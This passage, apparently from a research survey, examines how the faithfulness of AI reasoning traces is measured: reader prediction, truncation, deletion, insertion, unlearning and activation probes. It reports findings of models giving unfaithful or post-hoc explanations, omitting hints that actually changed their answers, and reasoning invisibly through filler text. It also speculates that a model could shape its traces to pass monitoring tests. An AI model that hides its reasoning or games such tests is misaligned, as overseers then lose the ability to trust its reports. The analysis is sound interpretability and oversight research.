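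Human experts, by contrast, treat one-sidedness as a sign of unfaithfulness. The annotators for *FaithCoT-Bench* sorted the signs of unfaithfulness they found into eight types. The second most common, at 19.74%, was selective explanation bias, where a trace justifies one answer and leaves out the doubt or the alternatives. An answer-predictability test gives such a trace a better score than an honest account of a close call.

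### Rerunning the answer

A tester can tell trace 1 from trace 2 by putting the prompt and the finished trace back into the model and asking for the answer again. *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* holds the text fixed, draws 16 continuations with the sampling settings that produced the trace, and computes the entropy of the answers. With so few samples, the estimate is biased, averaging about 0.05 bits too low for a nearly even choice, but this hardly matters here because the two traces give such different results. A model that answers "go" 60% of the time would give the same answer in at least 15 of 16 reruns in only about 0.3% of tests, while a model that answers "go" 99% of the time would do so in about 99% of tests.

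*The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* (2026) defines a similar quantity, stability, as the share of reruns from a given point in the trace that end in the original answer. Like low entropy, high stability doesn't guarantee a correct answer, because even reruns from very early in the trace can consistently end in the same wrong one.

When the options are lettered and the model's output probabilities are available, the tester can read off the probability of each letter. *Think Before You Lie* (Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2026) did this for everyday moral dilemmas, such as whether to accept a manager's praise for a teammate's work. Its results also show why the tester has to hold the trace fixed. By the end of its reasoning, the model gave its chosen option a probability above 0.9. Yet when models wrote new traces for the same dilemmas, a large proportion of the dishonest choices became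 honest. Writing new traces tests whether the deliberation could have gone differently. A tester who relied on that result would classify many of these choices as close calls, even though the model strongly favored one option by the end of the original trace.

Sampling settings can also hide indecision. Many models can be set to give their most probable answer every time. Such a model outputs "go" in every rerun whether the probability of "go" is 60% or 99%, so its measured indecision is zero and traces 1 and 2 look the same. The probabilities still differ, so recording them is better when the tester can get them.

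Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) use the same reasoning in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* to work out the best score a reader could get. In their test, a reader predicts the model's answers to slightly altered questions. If the model answers inconsistently, even a faithful explanation can't make it perfectly predictable. They therefore imagine an oracle that always predicts the model's most likely answer to each question. The oracle's accuracy is the consistency ceiling. Of the four traces here, trace 1 has a ceiling of 60% and trace 2 has a ceiling of 99%.

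The ceiling changes how a score should be read. Mayne and colleagues define normalized simulatability gain, or NSG, as the share of the possible improvement that an explanation delivers:

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

The 1 in the denominator means that NSG measures improvement against perfect prediction, even when perfect prediction is impossible. Suppose a reader predicts the answers to a set of close calls like trace 1 and is right 50% of the time without the traces and 58% with them. NSG is then 0.08 / 0.50, or 16%. Replacing the 1 with the ceiling of 60% gives 0.08 / 0.10, or 80%, so the traces helped the reader almost as much as any text could have. Mayne and colleagues report the ceiling alongside the score instead of using it in the calculation, and for the two models they checked, it accounted for less than half of the gap to a perfect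 score.

With log-loss, the correction subtracts the model's indecision, which gives the last column of the table. Trace 2 now stands out at 0.92, and trace 1 falls to 0.03. Trace 4 still looks good because the correction doesn't test whether the stated reasons were the real ones.

*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) proposes a similar correction for factual questions. It says the decisiveness of an answer's wording should match how consistently the model gives that answer across reruns. Because raw scores depend on how often a model is confident, it recommends a score that gives equal weight to each level of confidence. Testers could likewise compare traces only with others of similar rerun consistency. Otherwise a model that faces many close calls will rank below one that faces few, even if both report their reasoning equally well. Leading models score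 only 0.5 to 0.7 on the recommended measure, so testers can't assume that an undecided model will write undecided text.

Rerunning isolates the first part of the loss but leaves the other two mixed together. In principle the second part, I(A; P | C), is easy to get, because it is the average of the divergence that Jia and colleagues estimate as KL-DE, their completeness measure. On a model trained to repair code, however, the estimate depended strongly and irregularly on how certain the model was of its answers. A measure meant to capture only what the trace left out therefore also changes with the model's indecision.

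### When the trace states its conclusion

Adding the sentence "So she should go" to the end of trace 2 might raise the reader's probability for "go" to 95%, which would lower the loss from 1.00 to 0.12, the same as for trace 4. The new sentence gives no reason for the choice. The score improves only because the reader can copy the verdict, so the test is now measuring leakage.

Adding a verdict to trace 1 affects the model as well as the reader. A model that has just written "So she should go" will almost always answer "go", so the finished trace no longer counts as a close call, and the model's indecision adds almost nothing to the loss. Chance now determines which verdict the model writes in the trace, and in 40% of cases it would have written "So she should rest". Rerunning the model from just before the verdict would still show the 60/40 split, which would not appear in reruns from the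 end of the trace.

This probably describes most traces that researchers have tested. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* reports an experiment in which the model's answers varied little by the end of the trace. Close calls in the strict sense are therefore likely to be rare on benchmarks of that kind, and indecision probably lowers the scores of complete traces very little. But a high score on such a trace is weak evidence of faithfulness.

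Some researchers count a recoverable answer against the trace. *Measuring and Mitigating Post-hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) studies traces that a model writes with the answer already in view, and it uses probabilistic recovery of the answer as one sign of rationalization. An earlier version also measured the shape of the trace, on the theory that rationalizations explore too little and keep returning to the chosen answer. The researchers dropped this measure because it was strongly associated with the length of the trace and could miss a short, smooth trace that strongly encoded the answer. An exploratory trace could also get a high score without being any more tied to its answer. The amount of exploration in a trace therefore isn't a good guide to whether the outcome was open.

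A tester can avoid leakage by cutting the verdict from the trace, but that again penalizes indecision. To correct for this, the tester should measure the best achievable score at the same cut. If the reader sees everything except the last paragraph, the tester should also stop the model there and make it answer immediately, many times. If the model's answers split 60/40, the reader's 50/50 guess was close to the best possible, and the low score is no evidence that the trace left anything out. If the model instead answers "go" 99% of the time, something before the cut had already settled its answer, and the reader couldn't find it in the text.

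### Unstated weights

Defenders of answer-predictability tests argue that a trace deserves a low score if it lists reasons without their weights, because it is incomplete. Reruns show when this is right. If a model answers "go" in 99% of reruns from a balanced trace, something decisive is missing from the trace. If it answers "go" in only 60%, there was no decisive weight to report, and a trace that included one would have been false. Between these cases, the argument is stronger when the avoidable loss is larger. For a reader who stays at 50%, that loss is 0.28 bits if the model answers "go" 80% of the time and 0.53 bits if it does so 90% of the time.

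A trace can make the weight of a consideration explicit without using a number or leaving out the losing side. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) scores answers to moral dilemmas against lists of criteria. One criterion, for a dilemma about retracting a disputed paper, gives credit for explaining how competing considerations weigh against each other instead of just listing them. Trace 3 would meet this criterion and trace 2 would not.

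*Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (2026) records the weight of each consideration in more detail. A judge model reads each trace with a fixed list of considerations, marks each one as not mentioned, mentioned but not acted on, or mentioned and acted on, and then picks the one that most drives the stated decision. In trace 3, the judge would mark the tiredness as mentioned but not acted on and pick the promise as the main reason. In trace 2, it would have no basis for choosing. This seems a better way to enforce the defenders' demand than asking a reader to guess the answer, since a trace can pass without being one-sided. But the judge has only the text, so trace 4 would also pass even though its main reason is false, and exposing that requires changing the question.

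A model may also choose consistently for a reason unrelated to the merits of the options. Yuan and colleagues found that models tend to favor whichever option comes last in the prompt. If that is why "go" wins 99% of the time, trace 2 does omit a cause, and the defenders are right to mark it down. But the obvious fix, adding a claim that the promise matters more, would make the trace less faithful and still raise its score, because the test can't distinguish a true claim about weight from an invented one.

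### The closest experiments

No published study appears to compare how balanced and one-sided traces of equal faithfulness score with the same reader. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) evaluates simulatability alongside six other measures, but classifies it as a test for explanations given after the answer, not for reasoning traces.

Another part of the experiment by Yuan and colleagues comes closest to a direct test. They gave a reader, Gemini 3 Flash, traces in which Gemma 27B had reasoned about whether to be honest when honesty had a drawback. Half the traces led to an honest recommendation and half to a deceptive one. If a trace revealed the decision, they cut it off just before the sentence that did so. With three slightly different prompts, the reader correctly identified about 97% of the traces that led to honesty, but only about 53% of those that led to deception.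 The researchers observe that the traces often read like balanced overviews of the pros and cons.

This looks like a real example of trace 2. The model gave its recommendations a probability above 0.9, so its indecision could account for at most 0.47 bits of loss, and an oracle would have been right at least 90% of the time. Something the reader didn't find in the text was settling the matter in favor of deception.

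There are two reasons to be cautious about that conclusion. First, the cut traces averaged 996 words, against 1,237 for the full ones, so they lacked about a fifth of the text, possibly including the sentences that compared the reasons. The 0.9 figure describes the model after its full deliberation, and the paper doesn't report how sure the model was at the cut. Second, the traces were more informative than the 53% suggests. The reader labeled about 53% of the deceptive traces "deceptive", but only about 3% of the honest ones. Yuan and colleagues call the 53% no better than chance, but a reader guessing blindly would have applied the label equally often to both kinds. In a balanced sample, this reader's "deceptive" predictions would be right about 95% of the time. So the decision was predictable before it was stated in roughly half the deceptive traces, while the rest looked like traces that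 end in honesty.

In *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wan, Jia and Li (2025) measured how unsure small models were about multiple-choice questions before any reasoning, then had the models write traces. Four stronger models read each trace and voted on which answer it supported. The researchers treat agreement between that vote and the small model's final answer as a measure of faithfulness.

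In Wan and colleagues' main case, Mistral-7B on commonsense questions, the model wrote longer traces when it was less sure at the start. It spent more of the text on why the other options were wrong and was less likely to state a conclusion outright. The mismatch between the vote and the model's answer was also worst on these questions. This pattern would appear if readers mark down honest deliberation, but it would also appear if an unsure model followed its own reasoning less reliably. Wan and colleagues could have separated the two explanations by rerunning the answer from each finished trace, but they measured the model's uncertainty only before it began to reason.

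## Cutting, deleting and inserting reasoning steps

Reading a trace can't show whether the model needed its words. To find out, a tester has to change the words and see what the model does. Truncation, deletion and insertion tests do this without a reader, so they don't penalize a trace for being hard to predict. But they have other biases, some of which also penalize deliberation.

### Cutting the trace short

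A truncation test has four steps.

1. The model reads a question, writes a trace and answers.
2. The tester cuts the trace at several points, for example after each sentence.
3. The tester gives the model the question with each shortened trace and makes it answer at once.
4. The tester counts how often these answers match the original one.

The results form a curve showing the percentage of matching answers against the share of the trace kept. If the curve is flat and close to 100%, the model would have given the same answer with no trace. If it stays low and rises only near the end, the answer depended on the last part of the trace. A trace's commitment point is the point after which the answer no longer changes.

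In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) ran this test on a 175-billion-parameter assistant model with eight sets of multiple-choice questions. The traces averaged only four sentences. They summarized each curve by the area above it, which is zero if the answer never changes and larger the later the answer settles. The area was 0.44 for algebra word problems and 0.02 for easy school science. The trace changed the model's answer on more than 60% of the algebra problems, but on less than 10% of the questions in the three school science sets.

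The same study changed traces in three other ways. First, a second model put a mistake into one sentence, and the original model continued from there. For example, a trace about television ownership multiplied 30% by 24% and got 7.2%. After the second model changed 24% to 20%, the original model got 6%, which wasn't among the options, and chose 4.67%. Second, the traces were reworded. This barely affected accuracy, so the models probably weren't hiding useful information in their phrasing. Third, the trace was replaced with rows of dots, known as filler, which didn't improve accuracy over having no trace. Lanham and colleagues concluded that extra computation alone didn't explain why traces help, although experiments on newer models have since complicated this.

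They also warned against reading too much into an early commitment point. A trace can give the real reasons for an answer the model had already settled on, and a trace that did shape the answer can still misdescribe how it did so.

Bentham, Stringham and Marasovic (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, raised a different objection after repeating part of the experiment on three other families of models. They compared the answers each model gave with and without a trace. A weak model that favors one answer letter will often give the same answer both times, which makes its traces look unfaithful. After they corrected for this, the smaller models' unfaithfulness dropped significantly. The corrected measure was also strongly correlated with accuracy (R² = 0.74), so it may mostly reflect how well a model can do the task. A model that already knows the answer won't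 change it after writing a trace, even if the trace is honest.

Sarah's question has no correct answer that the model could already know, but a similar problem arises if the model has a firm preference. A model that nearly always puts promises first will answer "go" with or without a trace. A truncation test will then show that the trace made no difference to the answer, even if the promise did matter most, as the model wrote in the trace.

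### When the answer settles and when a reader can tell

Truncation and reader tests can give sharply different results for the same trace. Suppose a model writes three traces about Sarah, all ending in "go", and a tester cuts each one at every fifth of its length. At each cut, the tester makes the model answer and asks a reader, who can't see the question, to predict the final answer.

- The first trace weighs the promise against the tiredness and reaches its verdict in the last fifth. Stopped any earlier, the model answers "go" 60% of the time.
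- The second trace begins with "She should go" and spends the rest of its length on reasons.
- The third trace has the same words as the first, but the model had settled on "go" before it began to write.

| Trace | Model's agreement with no trace | Agreement from 20% to 80% | Area over the curve | Reader's average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decides at the end | 60% | 60% | 0.36 | 55% |
| Announces at once | 60% | 100% | 0.04 | 95% |
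| Settled beforehand | 100% | 100% | 0.00 | 55% |

The reader is right half the time until the verdict appears and always right afterwards, so averaging the reader's accuracy over the cuts heavily favors the trace that announces its answer at once. Truncation favors the trace that decides at the end, because the model's answer kept depending on text it hadn't yet written. Truncation also distinguishes that trace from the third one, which no reader could do because the two traces have identical words.

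The disagreement disappears if the reader sees the complete trace, because all three traces state the verdict. So it matters most in tests that show the reader only the start of a trace, such as those of Sivakumaran and colleagues and of Roytburg and colleagues.

A late commitment point doesn't prove deliberation either, because truncation shows when the model settled on an answer but not whether its reasons affected that answer. If the model wrote two irrelevant paragraphs and then picked a verdict at random, its curve would look like that of the first trace.

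*Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (Datta, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) made models answer after every sentence of much longer reasoning traces. Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model, changed its answer on only 32% of questions and wrote an average of 760 more tokens (words or parts of words) after the last change. On three much harder benchmarks, between 32% and 67% of the reasoning still came after the answer had settled.

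These averages hide large differences between tasks. Qwen3-4B never changed its answer on 98% of questions about which software tool to use, compared with 59% of multiple-choice questions and 19% of mathematics problems with numerical answers. "Decide early" therefore fits the tool choices but not most of the mathematics problems.

On multiple-choice questions, Datta and colleagues recorded only the model's most probable option, which also makes deliberation harder to detect. Suppose a model starts at 55% for "go" and reaches 97% after considering how tired Sarah is. Its top option never changes, so the test classifies the whole trace as explanation after the decision, although the reasoning removed most of the doubt. Recording the probabilities would reveal the change.

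Second, the researchers smoothed the results by ignoring a new answer until it had lasted several sentences. On the numerical problems, this reduced the average number of changes per trace from 7.2 to 1.6. They regard brief changes as noise, and many probably are, but a model that switches between "go" and "rest" as it considers reasons for each would produce the same pattern. A tester could distinguish noise from deliberation by forcing several answers at each point and checking whether the changes match the considerations in the text.

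Forcing an answer also makes the model respond earlier than it normally would, and reading its internal activity may give a different point at which it commits to an answer.

### When several reasons support the same answer

Testers delete sentences one at a time to find out which ones mattered. This works well when each step depends on the result of the one before, but badly when the answer is overdetermined, meaning it has more support than it needs.

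Suppose the model gives three reasons for Sarah to go: she promised, her mother is unwell, and she hasn't visited for months. Its one reason for her to rest is that she is tired. Each reason for going is worth one point and the tiredness is worth 1.5, so any two reasons for going outweigh it but one doesn't. The model adds up the points and uses only the reasons in its trace.

| Change to the trace | Points for going | Points for resting | Answer |
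|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 1.5 | Go |
| Delete one reason for going | 2 | 1.5 | Go |
| Delete the tiredness | 3 | 0 | Go |
| Delete two reasons for going | 1 | 1.5 | Rest |
| Reverse one reason for going | 2 | 2.5 | Rest |

No single deletion changes the answer, so a test that deletes one step at a time classifies all four steps as unnecessary, even though the model used all of them.

Deleting a reason for the winning side changes the answer only if the reason is worth more than the margin of victory. Here the margin is 1.5 points and each reason is worth one, so deleting one does not change the answer. If the example left out the months without a visit, the margin would be half a point, and deleting either of the two remaining reasons for going would change the answer. So a deletion test gives higher scores to closer decisions, which are harder for a reader to predict.

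Deletion tests also penalize any trace that presents both sides, because deleting a reason for the losing side only widens the margin and can never change the answer. In the version with two reasons for going, at most two of the three steps can count as necessary, however faithful the trace is. A trace that omitted the tiredness would not have this limit. A deletion test can therefore favor a less complete trace, just as a reader test can.

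Deleting reasons in combination solves the first problem. It makes sense to group sentences by consideration, because four considerations have only 16 possible combinations, while a trace of 12 sentences has 4,096. The tester can then calculate each reason's Shapley value, which is its average effect over every order in which the reasons could be added. If the tiredness is there from the start, the second reason for going to be added always changes the decision. Each of the three reasons for going is second in a third of the orders, so each gets a third of the credit instead of none.

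Reversing a reason is another solution. If the trace is edited so that Sarah's mother is well and would prefer to be left alone this week, going loses a point and resting gains one, and the answer changes. Truncation removes support for an answer, but an added mistake can also support a different one. This may partly explain why added mistakes changed answers more than truncation did on all eight of Lanham and colleagues' question sets.

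### Deleting knowledge as well as text

A model may still know what a deleted sentence said, so in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) changed the model instead of the text. They trained the model to be less likely to generate one step's content, then asked the question again without a reasoning trace. If the answer changed, they inferred that the model had been relying on that content. To check that the training hadn't damaged the model more broadly, they tested it on other questions, and its answers rarely changed.

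The experiments covered four small models and four sets of multiple-choice questions. Unlearning at least one reasoning step changed the answer to between 22% and 71% of the questions, depending on the model and question set. Unlearning identified more traces as faithful than adding mistakes did in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and question set.

When unlearning changes nothing, Tutek and colleagues recognize that it may have missed the model's real reasoning, that the trace may be unfaithful, or that the model may have used several valid lines of reasoning, so that losing one made little difference. They therefore treat their score as a lower bound on faithfulness. The same caution should apply to deletion tests, since removing one of Sarah's three reasons has no effect whether the tester removes it from the text or from the model's memory.

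Another limitation of the design is that it excludes every question on which writing a trace changed the original model's answer, and those are some of the clearest cases of deliberation in the text. The unlearned model answers without a trace, so the researchers used only questions that the original model answered the same way with and without one.

### Are most reasoning traces decorative?

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, applied single-step deletion to 16 recent models and concluded that most of them produce decorative reasoning. Their necessity score is the share of sentences whose removal changes the answer. Their sufficiency score is the share of sentences that, when shown to the model alone, still produce the original answer. The combined score is necessity × (1 − sufficiency), so a trace scores zero if no single deletion changes the answer.

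One task was to decide whether a short movie review was positive or negative. GPT-5.4 had a necessity of 0.1% and a sufficiency of 98.2%. For a review reading "very, very slow", the model wrote several sentences about the word "slow" and the critical tone, and each one alone was enough to produce "negative".

This task is poorly suited to detecting decorative reasoning by deleting one sentence at a time. A review often contains several signs of the same opinion, so a trace that mentions them all still supports the answer after one is deleted. The tester's prompt also included the review, so the model could still see the word "slow" after the tester deleted the sentence about it. In the sufficiency test, the model saw the whole review alongside each "lone" sentence. A model that ignored the trace would therefore get the same scores as one that considered each sign and found that they all agreed.

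Basu and Chakraborty recognize the problem of redundancy but argue that it can't explain such low scores. If a model has *k* separate routes to an answer, each enough by itself, they reason, then deleting a step disrupts at most 1/*k* of them, so necessity is at most 1/*k*. They conclude that a necessity of 0.1% would require at least 1,000 routes, which is absurd. But the inequality gives a maximum of 1,000 routes, not a minimum. Two routes are enough to bring necessity down to zero, because if the deletion disrupts one, the other still leads to the answer.

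Their own follow-up experiment suggests that redundancy matters. They wrote reviews with a single sign of opinion and others with conflicting signs, such as terrible acting but a beautiful story. Among the models they had classed as decorative, necessity was much higher on the conflicting reviews:

| Model | One sign | Conflicting signs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 3% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 8% | 28% |
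| GPT-OSS-120B | 18% | 30% |

The margin rule predicts this, because conflicting signs shrink the margin. Models whose traces seem decorative on easy reviews may therefore still use their reasoning when the signs conflict. Another possible explanation is that a model less sure of its answer is easier to sway with any change to the prompt, including the loss of an irrelevant sentence. Deleting irrelevant sentences from the same traces would help distinguish these explanations.

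Some of the study's high scores may reflect scoring errors. On the movie reviews, o4-mini had a necessity of 88.3% and a sufficiency of only 1.6%, which Basu and Chakraborty describe as genuine reasoning. But with only two possible answers, random guessing would match the original about half the time. A rate of 1.6% suggests that the model often returned no usable answer and that the scoring counted this as a change. On a news-sorting task, Claude Opus's necessity fell from 73% to 3.5% when the researchers corrected the program that extracted answers.

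A similar doubt affects the category they call scaffolding, in which a trace improves accuracy but no particular step seems to matter. Kimi-K2.5, their main example, got 96% of mathematics problems right with a trace and 2% without one. But without a trace it also got only 3% of the movie reviews right, far below the 50% expected from guessing. The researchers tried several prompt formats to rule out a formatting problem, and the model's accuracy was zero in all of them. That looks more like a failure to give an answer than an inability to judge reviews.

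Some of the traces are probably decorative. Asking Claude Opus and DeepSeek-V3.2 to reason about the reviews didn't improve their accuracy, and a capable model hardly needs five sentences of reasoning to classify "very, very slow" as a complaint. However, the study can't establish how common decorative traces are, because it can't distinguish a model that didn't use its stated reasons from one that had more reasons than it needed.

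### Inserting steps

Inserting text into a reasoning trace can reveal influence on the answer that deletion misses, because the tester can choose text that conflicts with the answer. Xiong, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Faithfulness of Thinking Drafts in Large Reasoning Models*, inserted false restatements of the answer options into the traces of six reasoning models. Some insertions moved every option to a different letter, and others corrupted the option the model had chosen. Each type was written either as ordinary forward reasoning or as backtracking.

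The scoring counts a response as faithful if the model rejects the false step and keeps its conclusion, or accepts the step and changes its conclusion to match. The model loses marks if it accepts the step but keeps its old conclusion, or rejects the step but changes its conclusion. This suits deliberation better than counting changed answers, since a model that considers a new point and rejects it has still responded to it.

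Models responded more faithfully to the backtracking insertions than to the forward ones in 21 of 24 comparisons. On graduate-level science questions with relabeled options, QwQ-32B responded faithfully to 40% of the forward insertions and 69% of the backtracking ones. Xiong and colleagues suggest that models sometimes ignore a forward step and continue their earlier reasoning.

That result weakens the case for Sivakumaran and colleagues' suggestion that frequent backtracking may be a sign of unfaithfulness. If anything, a "wait, let me check" seems to make a model more likely to take account of what follows. But the researchers wrote these steps themselves, and a model may respond differently to its own. The insertions were also factual errors about labels, which a careful model should correct. A closer test of deliberation would insert a new consideration, such as a visitor who is already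 keeping Sarah's mother company. A tester could estimate the margin directly by adding stronger and stronger reasons to rest until the answer changed.

Xiong and colleagues also changed the conclusion at the end of the trace and checked whether the final answer followed it. Reasoning models often write an explanation between the trace and the answer. The researchers found that this explanation frequently added reasoning and led to a different answer from the one in the trace, which they note can improve accuracy when the trace ended in a mistake. For Sarah, some of the weighing could therefore happen after the trace ends. Someone who read only the trace would miss it, as would a tester who reran the model from the finished trace but made it answer immediately.

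*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) describes a larger experiment, in which Hao, Chen and colleagues inserted hints into the traces of three reasoning models and collected 45,000 samples. The hints reliably changed the answers. When asked to explain the changed answers, the models failed to mention the most extreme hints more than 90% of the time and gave unrelated reasons instead.

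The text of a trace can strongly influence an answer, which counts against the view that traces generally have no effect on answers. But a sentence designed to change an answer is much more forceful than a typical paragraph about a promise, so its success doesn't show that the model relies on its ordinary reasoning as much. The disclosures were missing from explanations the models gave afterwards, which is a reason to distrust a model's later account of its trace but doesn't show that the trace itself was unfaithful.

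### Whether people can tell which steps matter

People who read a trace usually form a view of which sentences led to which others. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested how accurate these views are. They took traces that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B wrote for simple math problems, deleted one earlier sentence at a time, and had the model rewrite a later sentence. If the later sentence's meaning changed, they counted it as dependent on the deleted one.

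They then showed 80 people a later sentence with four earlier ones marked, and asked which of the four would change it if removed. The participants answered 50 questions each and were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Even on questions where at least half of them chose the same option, the most popular choice was right only about 40% of the time. Using a different method, Tutek and colleagues similarly found that people's ratings of how well a step supported the answer correlated at only 0.15 with the effect of unlearning that step.

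One of Levy and colleagues' examples suggests that people may not be entirely to blame for choosing the wrong sentence. A problem says that James runs three 60-meter sprints, three times a week, and the later sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." A natural choice is the earlier sentence that repeats the numbers from the problem, but the correct one is "Hmm, let me break this down step by step," because when that sentence is removed, the model starts working something out instead of restating the distance.

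Deleting the sentence with the numbers changes nothing because the problem also contains them. The answer key therefore leaves out any source of information that is duplicated elsewhere, as other single-deletion tests do. Participants who chose the sentence with the numbers may have correctly identified what the later sentence was based on but missed what prompted the model to write it at that point.

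Anyone who reads the complete trace about James can predict the answer, 540 meters, even if they can't tell which sentences influenced which. Success on an answer-predictability test therefore shows that a reader can recover the answer from the text, but not that they understand how the model reached it.

### Reasoning without writing it down

All of these tests are harder to interpret if a model can do some of its reasoning without writing it out. Lanham and colleagues' filler experiment found no sign of this in 2023. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, tried again with 13 newer models, putting a fixed sequence of irrelevant text, such as a list of animals, between the question and the answer. Many of the models did better with the filler, by up to 13 percentage points. With filler, Claude Opus 4.5 could also make its answers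 satisfy a hidden arithmetic rule without becoming less accurate on the main task.

*Reading Between the Dots* (2026) reports similar gains for Kimi K2.5 with its written reasoning turned off. The model produced the filler itself in 71% of attempts. In those attempts, its accuracy on systems of equations rose from 28.7% to 39.2% with 25 dots, and to 45.8% when it counted instead.

It isn't clear that the models always use filler to work on the question. In one case, with multiplication problems, Baherwani and colleagues found that filler still helped when they prevented it from drawing on anything before it. The effect varied with the task and the type of filler, and some types made models worse.

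These results mean that a sentence may help a model because of its length rather than its content. When deleting a sentence changes the answer, the tester should therefore also try replacing it with filler of the same length. If the original answer returns, the content probably didn't matter.

A model could also write down its reasons but weigh them internally. It might mention Sarah's promise and her tiredness, and compare the two internally as it writes. Truncation could then show that the answer wasn't settled until late in the reasoning, though a reader would find nothing in the text about how much each reason counted.

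This is likely to become more common. In an OpenAI study of how training affects the usefulness of traces for oversight, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) report that models reason better without a trace when the base model has lower perplexity, meaning that it predicts text better after its initial training. Some changes to model architecture also improve reasoning without a trace. In a LessWrong post, *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects further evidence of a strong correlation between perplexity and this ability, and urges all the leading developers to publish their figures. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, reports that safety researchers think one current model, OpenAI's Astra, already does less of its reasoning in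 visible text.

A model that can do more reasoning without writing it out will tend to reach its final answer earlier on the same question. Its truncation curve will be flatter and more of its sentences will seem unnecessary, even if its traces are just as faithful as an older model's. To compare the two fairly, a tester would need questions that are equally hard for each model to answer without a trace.

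Wang and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can make models better at controlling what appears in their traces. A model with that ability could state its answer early for a reader who sees only the opening, or delay it to do well on truncation tests, without changing how it reached that answer.

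## Comparing the reader with the model's internal commitment

When a reader can't predict the answer from the first half of a trace, the model may not have committed to one yet, or it may have committed at the start without stating it. The text can be the same in both cases, so researchers compare the reader's predictions with measurements of the model at the same point in the trace.

### Three predictions from the same text

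In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana and colleagues cut traces at many points and predicted the model's final answer in three ways.

1. A probe reads the model's activations, which are the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. The probe is a small classifier that has learned from other traces which activations go with which final answer.
2. A forced answer comes from the model itself, which has to choose an option at once, as in a truncation test.
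3. A reader, Gemini 2.5 Flash, gets the question, the options and the trace so far, and infers which option the model will choose.

The traces came from DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS-120B. Both models answered four-option questions from two sets. MMLU-Redux covers 57 subjects and mostly tests recall, while GPQA-Diamond has 198 graduate-level science questions that usually take several steps to solve.

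On DeepSeek-R1's MMLU traces, a probe that read a single position in the text predicted the coming answer correctly 32% of the time, not much better than guessing. The researchers instead used a probe that combines activations from all the text so far, which was right 88% of the time on average across the trace. They trained it only on MMLU, and its accuracy on GPQA-Diamond was 68% for DeepSeek-R1 and 51% for GPT-OSS. Some of that drop may be because the questions were unfamiliar to the probe, rather than because the model was undecided. Forced answers need no training, so they are a useful check on the probe's results.

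The reader was instructed to infer the model's choice from the text without solving the question itself. Describing or analyzing an option counted as neutral evidence, because models often review every option early on. To name an answer, the reader needed a directional cue, such as "this seems correct" or "we can rule this out". Without one, it had to reply "N/A" instead of guessing.

Under these rules, a paragraph about Sarah's promise and another about her tiredness would get an "N/A" until the text began to favor one side. An ordinary answer-predictability test would count that "N/A" against the trace, but here it counts only if the probe or the forced answer shows that the model had already settled on an answer.

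### The gap between the curves

On MMLU, the probe and the forced answers were accurate from the start of the trace, and the reader reached similar accuracy only later. On GPQA-Diamond, all three started out much less accurate and improved at more similar rates. Boppana and colleagues call the first pattern performative and the second genuine.

To measure the difference, they fitted a smooth curve to each method's accuracy, compared the curves' slopes at 5% intervals along the trace, and averaged the results.

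| Model and questions | Probe against reader | Forced answer against reader |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

These figures compare slopes, not levels. If the probe's accuracy rises from 90% to 100% over the trace while the reader's rises from 40% to 100%, the slopes are 0.10 and 0.60, so the measure is 0.50. If the probe instead goes from 60% to 100% and the reader from 30% to 70%, both slopes are 0.40 and the measure is zero, even though the reader is 30 points behind throughout. DeepSeek-R1's 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond therefore means that the gap stayed about the same size. Only the curves show that it was also small.

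GPT-OSS scored 0.227 on the same questions, about half its MMLU figure, so harder questions reduced the performative pattern without removing it. Difficulty also depends on the model. Boppana and colleagues tested smaller versions of DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU, and the probe for the smallest one started near chance and improved mostly in the second half of the trace. The small model had to work out questions that the large model could answer from memory.

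A steadily rising average can also hide sudden jumps in single traces. If ten traces each jump from a guess to near certainty at different points, their average climbs smoothly. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) reports jumps of this kind in three other models that were forced to answer after every sentence. In one model's traces, the largest single rise in confidence was typically 4.6 times the second largest. So the average curve for GPQA-Diamond doesn't show whether the model had already committed to an answer by the midpoint of a particular trace.

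### Do second thoughts show real doubt?

Boppana and colleagues also had Gemini flag the steps where a model backtracked, reconsidered or had a sudden realization. They picked out the confident traces, in which the probe gave one answer at least 90% probability throughout. Of DeepSeek-R1's 522 MMLU traces, 215 qualified. Gemini flagged 2.0% of the steps in these traces and 4.5% of the steps in the others. For GPT-OSS, the figures were 5.3% and 9.6%.

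The researchers conclude that second thoughts are usually genuine, which is some evidence against treating backtracking as a sign of unfaithfulness. But in their abstract they make the stronger claim that such moments occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in belief, and a rate that falls by about half doesn't support that. A reader who sees "Wait" in a trace still can't assume that the model was in doubt.

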